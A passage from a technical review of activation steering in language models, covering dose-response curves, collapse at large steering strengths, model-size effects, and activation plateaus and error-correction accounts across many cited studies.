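As α increases, the logarithm of this probability changes at a rate of M(z) minus the current probability-weighted average of M over all tokens. This average keeps rising because steering moves probability towards tokens with high scores. A typical token's probability therefore rises until the average exceeds the token's score, then falls. The only exceptions are the tokens with the highest score, which rise throughout, and those with the lowest, which fall throughout. Tokens in the target concept peak later than all others.

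The table shows an invented example with three tokens and a steering vector for joy.

| Dose α | "joyful" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at a dose of about 2.25 and then falls as "joyful" replaces it. The combined probability of the two joy words follows an S-curve, so a plot of "happy" alone would wrongly suggest that steering towards joy stops working after the peak. The second main result is that the probability of the target concept as a whole always rises with the dose. The curve is only approximately logistic, because the log-odds don't rise in a straight line. In the example, the combined log-odds of the two joy words grow by 1.2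 over the first unit of dose and by 1.8 over the fourth, because "joyful", which responds more strongly, makes up a growing share of the total.

Other concepts can behave differently. If a concept contains neither the highest-scoring nor the lowest-scoring tokens, its probability falls to zero at large doses in *both* directions. (The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but the formula in the theorem gives zero.)

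The third result concerns cross-entropy, the average loss on ordinary text. Near zero dose, it grows by ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over contexts. There is no linear term in α because perfect training has already minimised the loss, so a small step in either direction can only increase it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. However, the theorem covers only a perfectly trained model on its own training data, and it does not rule out a small improvement in a real model on some kinds of text.

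### Very large doses

In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit and the highest-scoring tokens eventually take all the probability. In a real transformer the logits stop growing, because the model rescales its state before every attention and MLP step and once more before the unembedding. Suppose a researcher adds αv to the state h at some layer. The final logits are then:

logits = unembedding applied to rescaled( h + αv + R(α) )

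R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Those layers receive rescaled inputs, so their outputs stay within a fixed bound however large α becomes. Eventually αv becomes much larger than both h and R(α), and the final rescaling divides out its length, leaving only the direction of v. The prompt affected the logits only through h and R(α), so it no longer has any influence.

If the added vector is ten times as long as the original state, for example, the new state points within 6 degrees of v for any prompt. The model's output approaches a fixed distribution, which can be computed by rescaling v and applying the unembedding directly, as in the logit lens. With a negative dose, it approaches the distribution for −v. Cross-entropy must therefore level off at both ends of the plot, so the plateau is not evidence of robustness. The proof assumes the researcher steers every position in the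 prompt. If some positions keep their original states, later layers can still read information from them.

We can learn about the vector itself from these limits. At α = 200, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the ten most probable next tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter" for a joy vector, and "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for a medical one. A vector for lying promoted "absurd" and "thieves" but also "truth".

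### Tests on eleven models

The experiments covered eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 passages expressing it. The negative set was usually 500 passages that the tested model generated from an empty prompt. The researchers added the resulting vector at every position in the prompt, in most cases at a middle layer.

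The probabilities of single tokens rose and fell as predicted across models and concepts. The plots follow only the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200, so they leave out most of the vocabulary. In the simplified model, these are the tokens with the highest M. In real models this held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones, which suggests that the theory predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens become most probable. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose in every model as α moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large doses.

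The S-curve was less reliable. At each dose, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to check whether each contained the concept. They report that the prediction was right more often than wrong, but it did worse when they steered early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. In some cases, the most probable token was a full stop or a dash over a range of doses, and the text degenerated before the concept could appear.

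One failure came from the judge. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise occurred because the judge counted outputs with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. The researchers added examples of what should not count to the judge's instructions, and most of the early rise disappeared. They also tried several judges. Three instruction-tuned models gave similar S-curves, while a small base model gave unreliable ones.

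Sampling can distort the curve too. The theorem describes the underlying probability of the concept's tokens, which may grow many times over and still be too small for the concept to appear in a few hundred completions. The measured curve then stays flat until the concept is common enough to appear in the samples, so the start of the rise looks more abrupt than it is.

### Inverted U-curves and straight lines

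Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different shape, an inverted U. They steered layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and the styles of pirates and Marie Curie, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The average trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the largest coefficients. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, gained from stronger steering.

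In the theory, single tokens rise and then fall because other tokens from the same concept overtake them, while the concept as a whole keeps rising. The decline of the whole trait in the inverted U must therefore have another cause.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly straight lines. The researchers steered 14 models along directions for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), using seven relative doses between −0.2 and 0.2. They measured each model's average rating on a moral questionnaire, calculated from the probabilities of the five possible answers. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, a straight line fitted the results with an R² of at least 0.90 (1 would be a perfect fit).

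This figure is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. For each combination, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and chose the one with the steepest slope among those that met the R² threshold. Each of the 68 successes therefore means that at least one layer met the threshold, which doesn't show that a typical layer gives a straight line. An S-curve can also pass the threshold easily. On the same seven doses, a perfect logistic curve that climbs from 12% to 88% has an R² of 0.99, and one from 2% to 98% has an R² of 0.94.

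The range of doses may therefore explain why one team sees a line and another an S-curve. The choice of measure could explain the difference between the S-curve and the inverted U. Taimeskhanov and colleagues originally told their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A reply that repeated "murderous deadly terror" fifty times would count as evil on that test. A judge scoring how well a reply exhibits a trait might well mark it down, so the same incoherent replies could keep one curve high and lower the other.

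Range is the best supported of these explanations, because the log-odds in *Why Steering Works* followed a straight line only at small doses and levelled off at large ones. But Yu and colleagues went above 0.2 only when checking general ability, not on the questionnaire, so it is unclear where their lines would bend. The evil experiment shows that changing the judge's instructions can change the shape of a curve, but none of these studies tested this directly by scoring the same replies with both a permissive judge and a strict one. The evidence for the role of coherence is correlational. Bas and Novak found that coherence and trait expression declined together at high coefficients, but they did not plot the trait score for coherent replies alone.

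Discarding broken replies can also remove the falling side of a curve. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots sycophancy against the steering coefficient but leaves out conditions in which the text had degraded, including some for a Qwen model at coefficients of ±500. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how steering affects sycophancy in a working model, but the resulting curve can't show whether the effect would have reversed.

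The shape of the curve also depends on the trait being steered. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three shapes in a single model. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's tendency to ask the user without replacing it with another behaviour.

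The paper argues that coherence depends on the direction of the push as well as its size, because the model stayed coherent at a coefficient of 3 for autonomy but not for deference. However, the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so a simple limit on size could also explain the result.

### The usable window

There may be a useful range of doses between the point where steering starts to change behaviour and the point where the model breaks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the upper limit first, by looking for the dose at which a few tokens dominate or the output stops depending on the prompt. A researcher can then search lower doses for the one that most increases the concept while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

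The upper limit on steering strength depends heavily on where the researcher adds the vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) chose maximum coefficients for a Gemma model by checking when its text became corrupted. The maximum was 50 for steering only the last prompt token, 5 for every prompt token, and 3 for the prompt and reply together.

*Why Steering Works* offers an explanation for the collapse. It assumes that a model's activations on ordinary text lie near a manifold, a thin and possibly curved region of activation space. Later layers have learned to process activations in that region. A small step along v stays close to it, but a large step produces activations that those layers cannot process reliably.

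To turn this into a formula, the paper separates two quantities. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that expresses the concept against a matched answer that expresses its opposite. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives *either* of those two answers. If m is the dose, the formulas are:

preference = (am + c) × D(m) + b

utility = u × D(m) + w

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

D measures how well the later layers can still process the state. It equals 1 at m₀, where the steering line meets the manifold, and decays on either side at a rate set by L and p. Positive and negative doses have separate values of m₀, L and p. Close to m₀, D is nearly constant and preference changes linearly with m. Further out, D shrinks as am grows, and at large doses their product varies as m^(1 − 2p). Preference therefore falls back if p is above ½, levels off if p is ½, and keeps growing ever more slowly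 if p is below ½.

The formulas closely fitted measurements from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99 for preference and 0.96 to 0.99 for utility. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and can produce a line, a plateau or an inverted U, so a close fit isn't strong evidence for the manifold. The fits also infer D from the output, without measuring how far the activations have moved from ordinary ones. Utility is also a flawed measure of coherence, because it falls when a model switches to a sensible but differently worded third answer, just as it does when the model produces nonsense.

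Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, trained autoencoders on a model's activations to learn the shape of the manifold. For 500 pairs of points, they divided the length of the shortest path along the manifold by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1, and it varied between concepts. Their method of steering along a curved path outperformed straight-line steering on many traits in two small models. In artificial data, its advantage was greatest when the manifold was strongly curved.

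The better steering results support the off-manifold account. The ratio is harder to interpret because Raval and colleagues define the straight-line distance in the autoencoder's compressed space but the path length in terms of the original activations. Unless the two scales were matched, the ratio could be above 1 even if the space were flat and the autoencoder had only shrunk it.

Even inside the window, steering may not be the best way to control a model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found that some activation steering methods changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but all of these also caused more side effects overall. Methods that trained their interventions generally did better than those that didn't.

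### Models that recover in the middle of an answer

A steered model sometimes returns to the original question while the steering is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while steering every generated token towards an unrelated feature. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability while steering it towards a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant answer with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

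Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of its replies, and in about half of those the last attempt was better than the first, giving a recovery rate of 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. None of the 7,892 replies generated without steering contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. They also steered the models at different depths, 41% of the way through the layers in the 70B model and between 48% and 62% in the others, which left the largest model more layers in which to correct the change.

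Recovery was most common in a narrow range of doses, slightly below the dose at which the average first attempt scored 30 out of 100. Weaker steering rarely pushed the model off topic, and stronger steering left it unable to write a coherent correction. The peak is uncertain because it reflects about two successes in roughly 226 replies, a recovery rate of 1.0%.

In the first of two controls, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic reply and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and improved the answer about 95% of the time. A model can therefore restart an off-topic reply based on the text alone, without detecting any change to its activations.

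The second control tested whether relevant text alone keeps the model on topic after a restart. With steering active, continuations scored 8.7 without any earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written by the unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's wording or from an internal process that counteracts the steering.

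An average score on a dose-response curve can therefore combine replies that stayed off topic with replies that recovered. Explicit restarts are too rare to affect most curves much, but the judge counted only those and would have missed a gradual return to the topic. Prompting can also make restarts far more common. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of replies with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

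### Does the window narrow in larger models?

If larger models resist weak steering better but still break under strong steering, the range of usable doses should shrink. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that this is already happening, based on experiments with Gemma 3 models of different sizes. In the main test, the models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered along the difference between "owl" and "hawk". One curve showed how often the answer contained "owl", and another showed the loss of performance on five short Python problems. The usable range was the doses at which "owl" appeared often and the performance loss was still low. It shrank as the models grew, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The same trend appeared with two further questions in the three smaller models.

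These tests are narrow because the vector came from a single pair of words and the coding test had only five problems, so its scores can change only in steps of 20 percentage points if each answer is marked right or wrong. The post's author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make false facts unusually hard to induce. A commenter who recommended steering more layers reported no clear decline between 270 million and 12 billion parameters with a different method.

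Other evidence on size is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect on larger models, and fitted an exponential decline to the results. The curve has three constants and the study used only three models, so the close fit doesn't show that the formula is right. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared versions of OLMo with 7 and 32 billion parameters on a combined measure of steering success, coherence and diversity. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 of 16 configurations and the larger model in 2.

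By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering generally worked better in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of concepts that could be steered rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect more than tripled, with little change between the two largest models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* found no clear trend in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but it reports a positive effect in all five of the larger models it covers, which had 24 to 72 billion. Simple vectors may well have a smaller range of usable strengths in some large models, but these results don't support a general rule that steering stops working as models get larger.

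### When the curve is flat

A flat dose-response curve can mean that the model doesn't respond to a concept or that the vector is poor. In *Why Steering Works*, Gemma and Qwen both scored 50% on a test of psychopathic tendencies before steering. Steering with a difference of averages raised the score to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. Trained vectors, added in the same way, raised it to 97 to 99% in Gemma and 88 to 98% in Qwen.

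Yu and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along the authority direction had less than a fifth of the effect of steering along the care direction. When they built a new direction from the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to the original one, the response to authority became noticeably steeper. In this model, the new directions lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by about 3.4 percentage points at the largest doses, compared with at most 0.6 for the original kind of vector.

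The number of examples used to build a vector also affects the curve. When Bas and Novak built vectors for a vegan persona, those built from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those built from many kept improving at higher ones. Across the 50 behaviours, how far apart the positive and negative examples were had almost no correlation with steering success (r = −0.045), so this separation is a poor way to judge a vector.

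A steering vector that works at one layer or on one task can fail on another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that steering has little effect at layers where the model represents a concept but that representation does not line up with the output. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that asked for a particular style, and their effects dropped significantly when the model had to summarise text or write emails.

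A feature can look inert on a dose-response plot because the doses tested were too small. In the 9-billion-parameter model that *Look Before You Steer* studied, most features at layer 36 needed coefficients larger than any the researchers had tried.

Prompting can show whether the model is capable of the behaviour at all. Bas and Novak's steering vectors for public figures scored an average of 51.4 on trait expression, whereas asking the same Llama model to play the part scored 89.1. The model could clearly imitate Marie Curie, so the low score under steering reflects the limits of the vector, the layer or the dose. A flat curve is better evidence of an unresponsive model when prompting also fails and when several kinds of vector have no effect across many layers at doses up to collapse.

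## Flat stretches and sudden jumps between two prompts

Adding enough of a steering vector takes an activation far from anything the model produces on ordinary text. An interpolation experiment instead moves the activation gradually from its value on one prompt to its value on another, so it has a natural end point. When the two prompts call for different continuations, the output often hardly changes at first, changes rapidly near the middle, and then hardly changes again. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

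### The interpolation experiment

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, use pairs of prompts that differ only in their last token. After "The house at the end of the street was very", the model's top prediction is "quiet". After "The house at the end of the street was in", it is "a". The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activation at the last token after the first layer. Call these activations A (for "very") and B (for "in").
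2. Run the first prompt again, but replace A with the blend A + α(B − A).
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the final state at the last position, just before the unembedding.
4. Calculate d(α), the Euclidean distance between this state and the one from the unmodified run.
5. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1, and plot d(α)/d(1).

The two prompts have identical activations at every earlier position, because activations at one position cannot depend on later tokens. At α = 1 the run therefore matches an ordinary run on the second prompt. Some researchers blend along an arc instead of a straight line, so a given α produces a slightly different blend.

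Janiak and colleagues tried three pairs of prompts they considered dissimilar, including this one, and three they considered similar, such as prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the dissimilar pairs gave flat stretches at both ends with a sharp jump between them, while the similar pairs gave nearly straight lines. For the dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the top two predictions changed in much the same way as the distance, so the jump also appeared in the model's predictions.

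They conclude that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions, which are parts of activation space where small changes hardly affect the output, and that similar prompts share one. Two activations in the same stable region still give a straight rising line, because dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1. Suppose the output moves 5 units in total between two similar prompts, at a steady rate. Between two dissimilar prompts, it moves 5 units over the first 40% of the blend, 90 over the next 20% and 5 over the rest. The plot shows a straight line for the similar pair and a plateau for the dissimilar one, even though the output moves more than twice as fast on that plateau as on the line. Printing d(1) beside each curve would keep readers from concluding that the output moves faster on the line.

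The right-hand plateau needs some care as well, because d(α) measures distance from only one end. A flat stretch there means that the output stays equally far from the first prompt's output, but not necessarily that it is close to the second's. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, use both ends. If x is the output for a blend, and a and b are the outputs for the two prompts, they plot:

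‖x − a‖ / ( ‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖ )

This ratio is 0 at the first prompt's output and 1 at the second's, but it is 0.5 for any output equally far from both, including one that resembles neither.

The labels "similar" and "dissimilar" also depend on judgement. Janiak and colleagues count "picked up the phone to call her" and "picked up the phone to call him" as dissimilar, but "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in" as similar. They report that a larger analysis also linked the curve's shape to similarity. But in the bigger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less, perhaps because a more capable model makes more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

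### Model size and training

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond six chosen pairs. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books and ran the test on Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The median curve was sharper in larger models. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, and the jump grew steeper with more training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one.

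The jump comes at different doses for different pairs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) blended pairs of activations from GPT-2 small. The steepest point came on average 52% of the way from one activation to the other, ranging from about 30% to 70%. If jumps came at more consistent doses in larger models, the median curve would look steeper even if no single curve had changed. Janiak and colleagues rule this out by finding each curve's maximum slope and then taking the median of those slopes, which also rose with model size and training.

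Unrelated prompts also make the results harder to interpret as a move from one text to another. The researchers replace only the activation at the last position, so later layers still read the first prompt's activations at every earlier position. At α = 1 the model is therefore in a hybrid state that neither prompt would produce by itself. The results still show that the response is nonlinear.

The effect of size may partly be an effect of depth. The larger OLMo model has 32 layers and the smaller one has 16, and Shinkle and Heimersheim later found that jumps sharpen as a change passes through more layers. Depth could not explain any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, because both have 28 layers.

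Janiak and colleagues describe these as initial results on a handful of relatively small models. They also saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and do not explain why. This exception does not seem to hold for every Gemma model and kind of test. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, although they moved activations in chosen directions rather than towards another prompt's activation.

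In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) ran a related experiment on models with up to about 32 billion parameters. They damaged questions by deleting, replacing or scrambling words, then moved the last position's activation from its value on the clean question to its value on the damaged one. They compared the change in the logit of interest with a straight-line prediction based on the logit's slope at the clean end. A quarter of the way along, the prediction was close in every case. At the full distance, its error was about eight times larger for questions that the damage made the model answer wrongly than for those it still got right.

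This fits the idea that prompts with the same continuation share a stable region, but it is weak evidence for plateaus because four doses are too few to locate a jump. Also, the contrast was greatest at the final layer, where almost no computation remains to create a plateau.

### Two-dimensional slices

A curve shows only the points on one path between two activations. Janiak and colleagues also drew coloured maps of a plane through three activations, A, B and C, each from a different prompt. If P is the point on the line through A and B that lies closest to C, every point on the plane can be written as:

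X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P)

They varied α and β from −0.25 to 1.25, so the map extends a little beyond the three activations. At each point they patched X into a run on A's prompt and measured how far the output was from A's normal output. They divided this distance by the largest one on the map and subtracted the result from 1 to get the amount of red. They calculated the amount of green in the same way using B's prompt, and the amount of blue using C's. In a pure red area, the model behaves much as it does at A.

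The map for an untrained OLMo-7B is a smooth blend of colours. Over 2.75 trillion tokens of training, patches of solid colour form and the borders between them sharpen. In some maps, existing regions seem to split during training, so curves may become steeper on average both because there are more borders and because each one is sharper.

These maps are easy to over-interpret. Each point combines the results of three runs with different prompts, so its colour doesn't describe a single output. Areas where the output resembles none of the three references are dark, so two different regions of that kind would look the same. Each colour is also scaled by the largest distance on the map, so one extreme point can make everything else look more uniform. The plane was chosen to pass through three real activations and is a tiny part of a space with 4,096 dimensions.

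Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, draw another kind of map, which needs no reference outputs. They take a sphere centred on the origin that passes through the directions of three activations, and calculate how much a block of layers stretches each small patch of its surface. The layers stretch the dark areas least. All activations on the sphere have the same length, which avoids the problems that very long activations cause on a flat plane. In OLMo 3 7B, each of the three activations sits in its own dark basin, and bright ridges separate the basins. The colours show how sensitive the layers are at each point, but not what the model would output there.

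### How the jump builds up

Shinkle and Heimersheim studied where plateaus come from in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large, using prompt pairs such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They blended each pair's activations early in the model and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus further and sharpened the jump between them. Blending at a later layer left fewer layers before the output and gave a gentler curve. When they kept the number of intervening layers fixed, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, though the effects were similar.

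A simple example shows how weak steps can add up. Let t be how far the state has moved from A's side to B's, and suppose that each layer changes it to:

f(t) = 2 × max(0, t − 0.25) − 2 × max(0, t − 0.75)

This function is 0 up to t = 0.25, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from t = 0.75 onwards. After one layer, the rise takes up half the range of blends. After two layers it takes up a quarter, from 0.375 to 0.625, and after five it takes up only 3%, so five mild nonlinearities together produce what looks like a step. The jump still has a finite width, which matters for whether it counts as a phase transition.

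Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the components responsible for the plateaus by freezing the output of one type at its average over all the blends, so that it could no longer respond to the change. Freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. They also tested a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the step that rescales the state before each component, and its curves were almost the same. Plateaus therefore don't require LayerNorm, although it might still contribute to them in models that have it.

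The MLPs' sensitivity also spiked at the blends where the output jumped. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured sensitivity as the overall size of the matrix of derivatives of each MLP's output with respect to its input. The spikes were broad in early layers and narrow in later ones, as one would expect if early layers had already pulled most blends towards one end or the other.

No single neuron seems to be responsible for the jump. In Qwen2-0.5B, Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gating units in the last layer's MLP changed sign between one end of the blend and the other, although the output jumped only once. In GPT-2 Large, MLP units changed sign more often around the jump than elsewhere, even after adjusting for the greater distance the state moved there.

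It is less clear that attention plays only a minor role in general. These experiments change only the last position, so attention can't bring in altered information from other positions. The change can affect only how much weight the last position gives to earlier tokens and what it reads from itself. If the altered token came earlier in the prompt, attention would have to carry the change to the last position, and the softmax that sets attention weights can produce plateaus. Repeating the freezing experiment with a change to an earlier token would test this.

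### Real activations and artificial ones

The experiments so far begin at activations that the model computed from text. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) tested whether other starting points also have plateaus. Activations from GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text were rotated towards random vectors, with each activation's length kept constant. The KL divergence of the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Rotations that started from activations drawn at random from a normal distribution showed no such flat stretch.

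Any smooth response starts flat on a KL plot, and Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the final state just before the unembedding. This effect of KL can't explain why real and random starting points give different curves, since it affects both. Heimersheim also reported that the difference vanished when he perturbed the twelfth and last layer instead of the second, so it arises in the layers between. But KL is a poor guide to how flat a plateau is. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations instead, the stretch before the jump was a sloping line.

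To find out what makes real activations special, they then built artificial ones using a sparse autoencoder. For each real activation, they replaced every active feature with another that was active about equally often in ordinary text, keeping the original strength. In a more careful version, they also chose replacements that roughly preserved the angles between the strongest feature's direction and the others. If an activation is just a sum of independent features, these artificial activations should behave like real ones.

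Artificial activations behaved nearly like real ones when used as targets. When the researchers started from a real activation and moved towards different kinds of target, the steepest rise came after an average distance of 20.6 for real targets, 21.7 for the more careful artificial ones and 26.2 for random ones. (A typical activation is about 56 long.) But when they started from artificial activations, the output moved away sooner than it did from real ones. The simpler artificial activations had the weakest plateaus, and the plateaus around the more careful ones were no stronger than those around random activations. Error in the autoencoder's reconstruction explained little of the difference. The researchers measured how far they could push an activation before the output had moved a fixed distance, so the results show that plateaus around artificial activations are weaker, but not that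 they are absent.

Finlayson and colleagues found a similar contrast in three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output of a few middle layers changed with the angle. Between two real activations, the speed usually had a peak, which they call a barrier. There was generally no barrier between two artificial activations, which they made by sampling from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, or by shuffling each coordinate among real ones. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After a single layer, the speed curves for real and artificial activations looked much the same, which fits Shinkle and Heimersheim's finding that jumps build up gradually.

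### Error correction or just correct behaviour?

One explanation for plateaus comes from the theory of superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, every active feature slightly disturbs the readings of many others. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that a network d units wide can compute with roughly d^1.5 yes-or-no features in this way, provided only a few are active at once. The disturbances could grow exponentially in a deep network, so the paper's construction includes layers that shrink them.

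Such error correction would produce plateaus. If a layer rounds a reading of 0.1 to 0 and one of 0.9 to 1, a small change to the activation has no effect, but a change large enough to push the reading past the threshold alters the result. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 small "weak evidence" for this kind of mechanism.

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that we should expect plateaus even without superposition. The right continuation of a text rarely depends on small variations in it, so a model that predicts well must give similar outputs for similar activations. Good prediction doesn't require the same consistency around activations that no text produces. If the model also reads information along particular directions, most random changes to an activation will have little effect, because they are nearly at right angles to those directions.

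Heimersheim agreed that his results did not show whether the model uses superposition, but replied that the argument explains why a good model *should* be insensitive to small changes, not how it achieves this. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since training could reward stable predictions and the model could produce them through error correction.

The artificial activations are a problem for the simplest error-correction explanation. If the autoencoder's features are the ones the model computes with, the model should clean up an activation made from a plausible number of them at plausible strengths as easily as a real one. The weaker plateau for artificial activations suggests that the autoencoder has found the wrong features or that the model depends on which features occur together. The commenter's argument explains the result more directly, since no text produces these combinations.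 But it doesn't predict how closely an artificial activation must resemble a real one to have a plateau, so it is harder to refute.

Both accounts predict that a model responds more to changes along the directions it uses than to changes along random ones. Heimersheim and Mendel seemed to find this, because the output changed sooner when they moved from one real activation towards another than when they moved towards a random vector. They later lost confidence in the result because of *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024). Moving from an activation x towards a target y adds a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. Lee and Heimersheim instead added to x the difference between two *other* activations. The average KL divergence was then nearly the same whether those two were real or random with matching statistics.

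This correction leaves little of the original evidence for sensitive directions. It doesn't affect the evidence for plateaus around real activations, which comes from comparing starting points. It also doesn't show that feature directions are ordinary, since the difference between two real activations mixes many features. But it does make interpolation curves harder to interpret, because moving the blend from A towards B removes some of A as well as adding more of B. The curve alone can't show whether the output jumps because the model has lost information from A or gained information from B.

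Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a more specific test. If a model cleans up each feature separately, then a change split between two features should have to be larger to leave the plateau than a change along either one. Suppose that a push of size 1 along either direction is just enough. They fit the boundary for mixtures with this formula, where x and y are the amounts of push along each direction:

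x^p + y^p = 1

With p = 2 the boundary is a circle, so only the total size of the push matters. As p increases, the circle bulges towards a square, where each direction has its own threshold. An equal mixture of the two directions reaches the boundary at size 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1 when p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, such as sentences about men and women, and 2.19 for features from a sparse autoencoder. For three kinds of control, it was between 1.97 and 2.02. One control averaged the differences between randomly paired activations, so it had the statistics of real activations but no common concept. In the other five models, p was also above 2 for the prompt-based directions, and it fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts.

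The result is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a push along a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true features to give a higher p. In an artificial network whose features they knew, p was 3 to 3.4 for the exact directions and 2.3 to 2.6 when the directions were moderately wrong. But the experiment on the language model covers only a few dozen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a model with a separate threshold for each of those concepts could give the same result without representing more features than it has dimensions. The finding supports some form of correction that favours particular directions, but it does not establish superposition. In preliminary attempts, searching for the directions with the highest p did not recover features.

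A different form of error correction might move activations back towards the region where those from ordinary text lie, without treating individual features. Finlayson and colleagues found some evidence for this. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones often shrank at first and then began to grow at close to the normal rate. This suggests that they had moved closer to that region. It doesn't show that the model had corrected an error, since an artificial activation has no correct value to recover.

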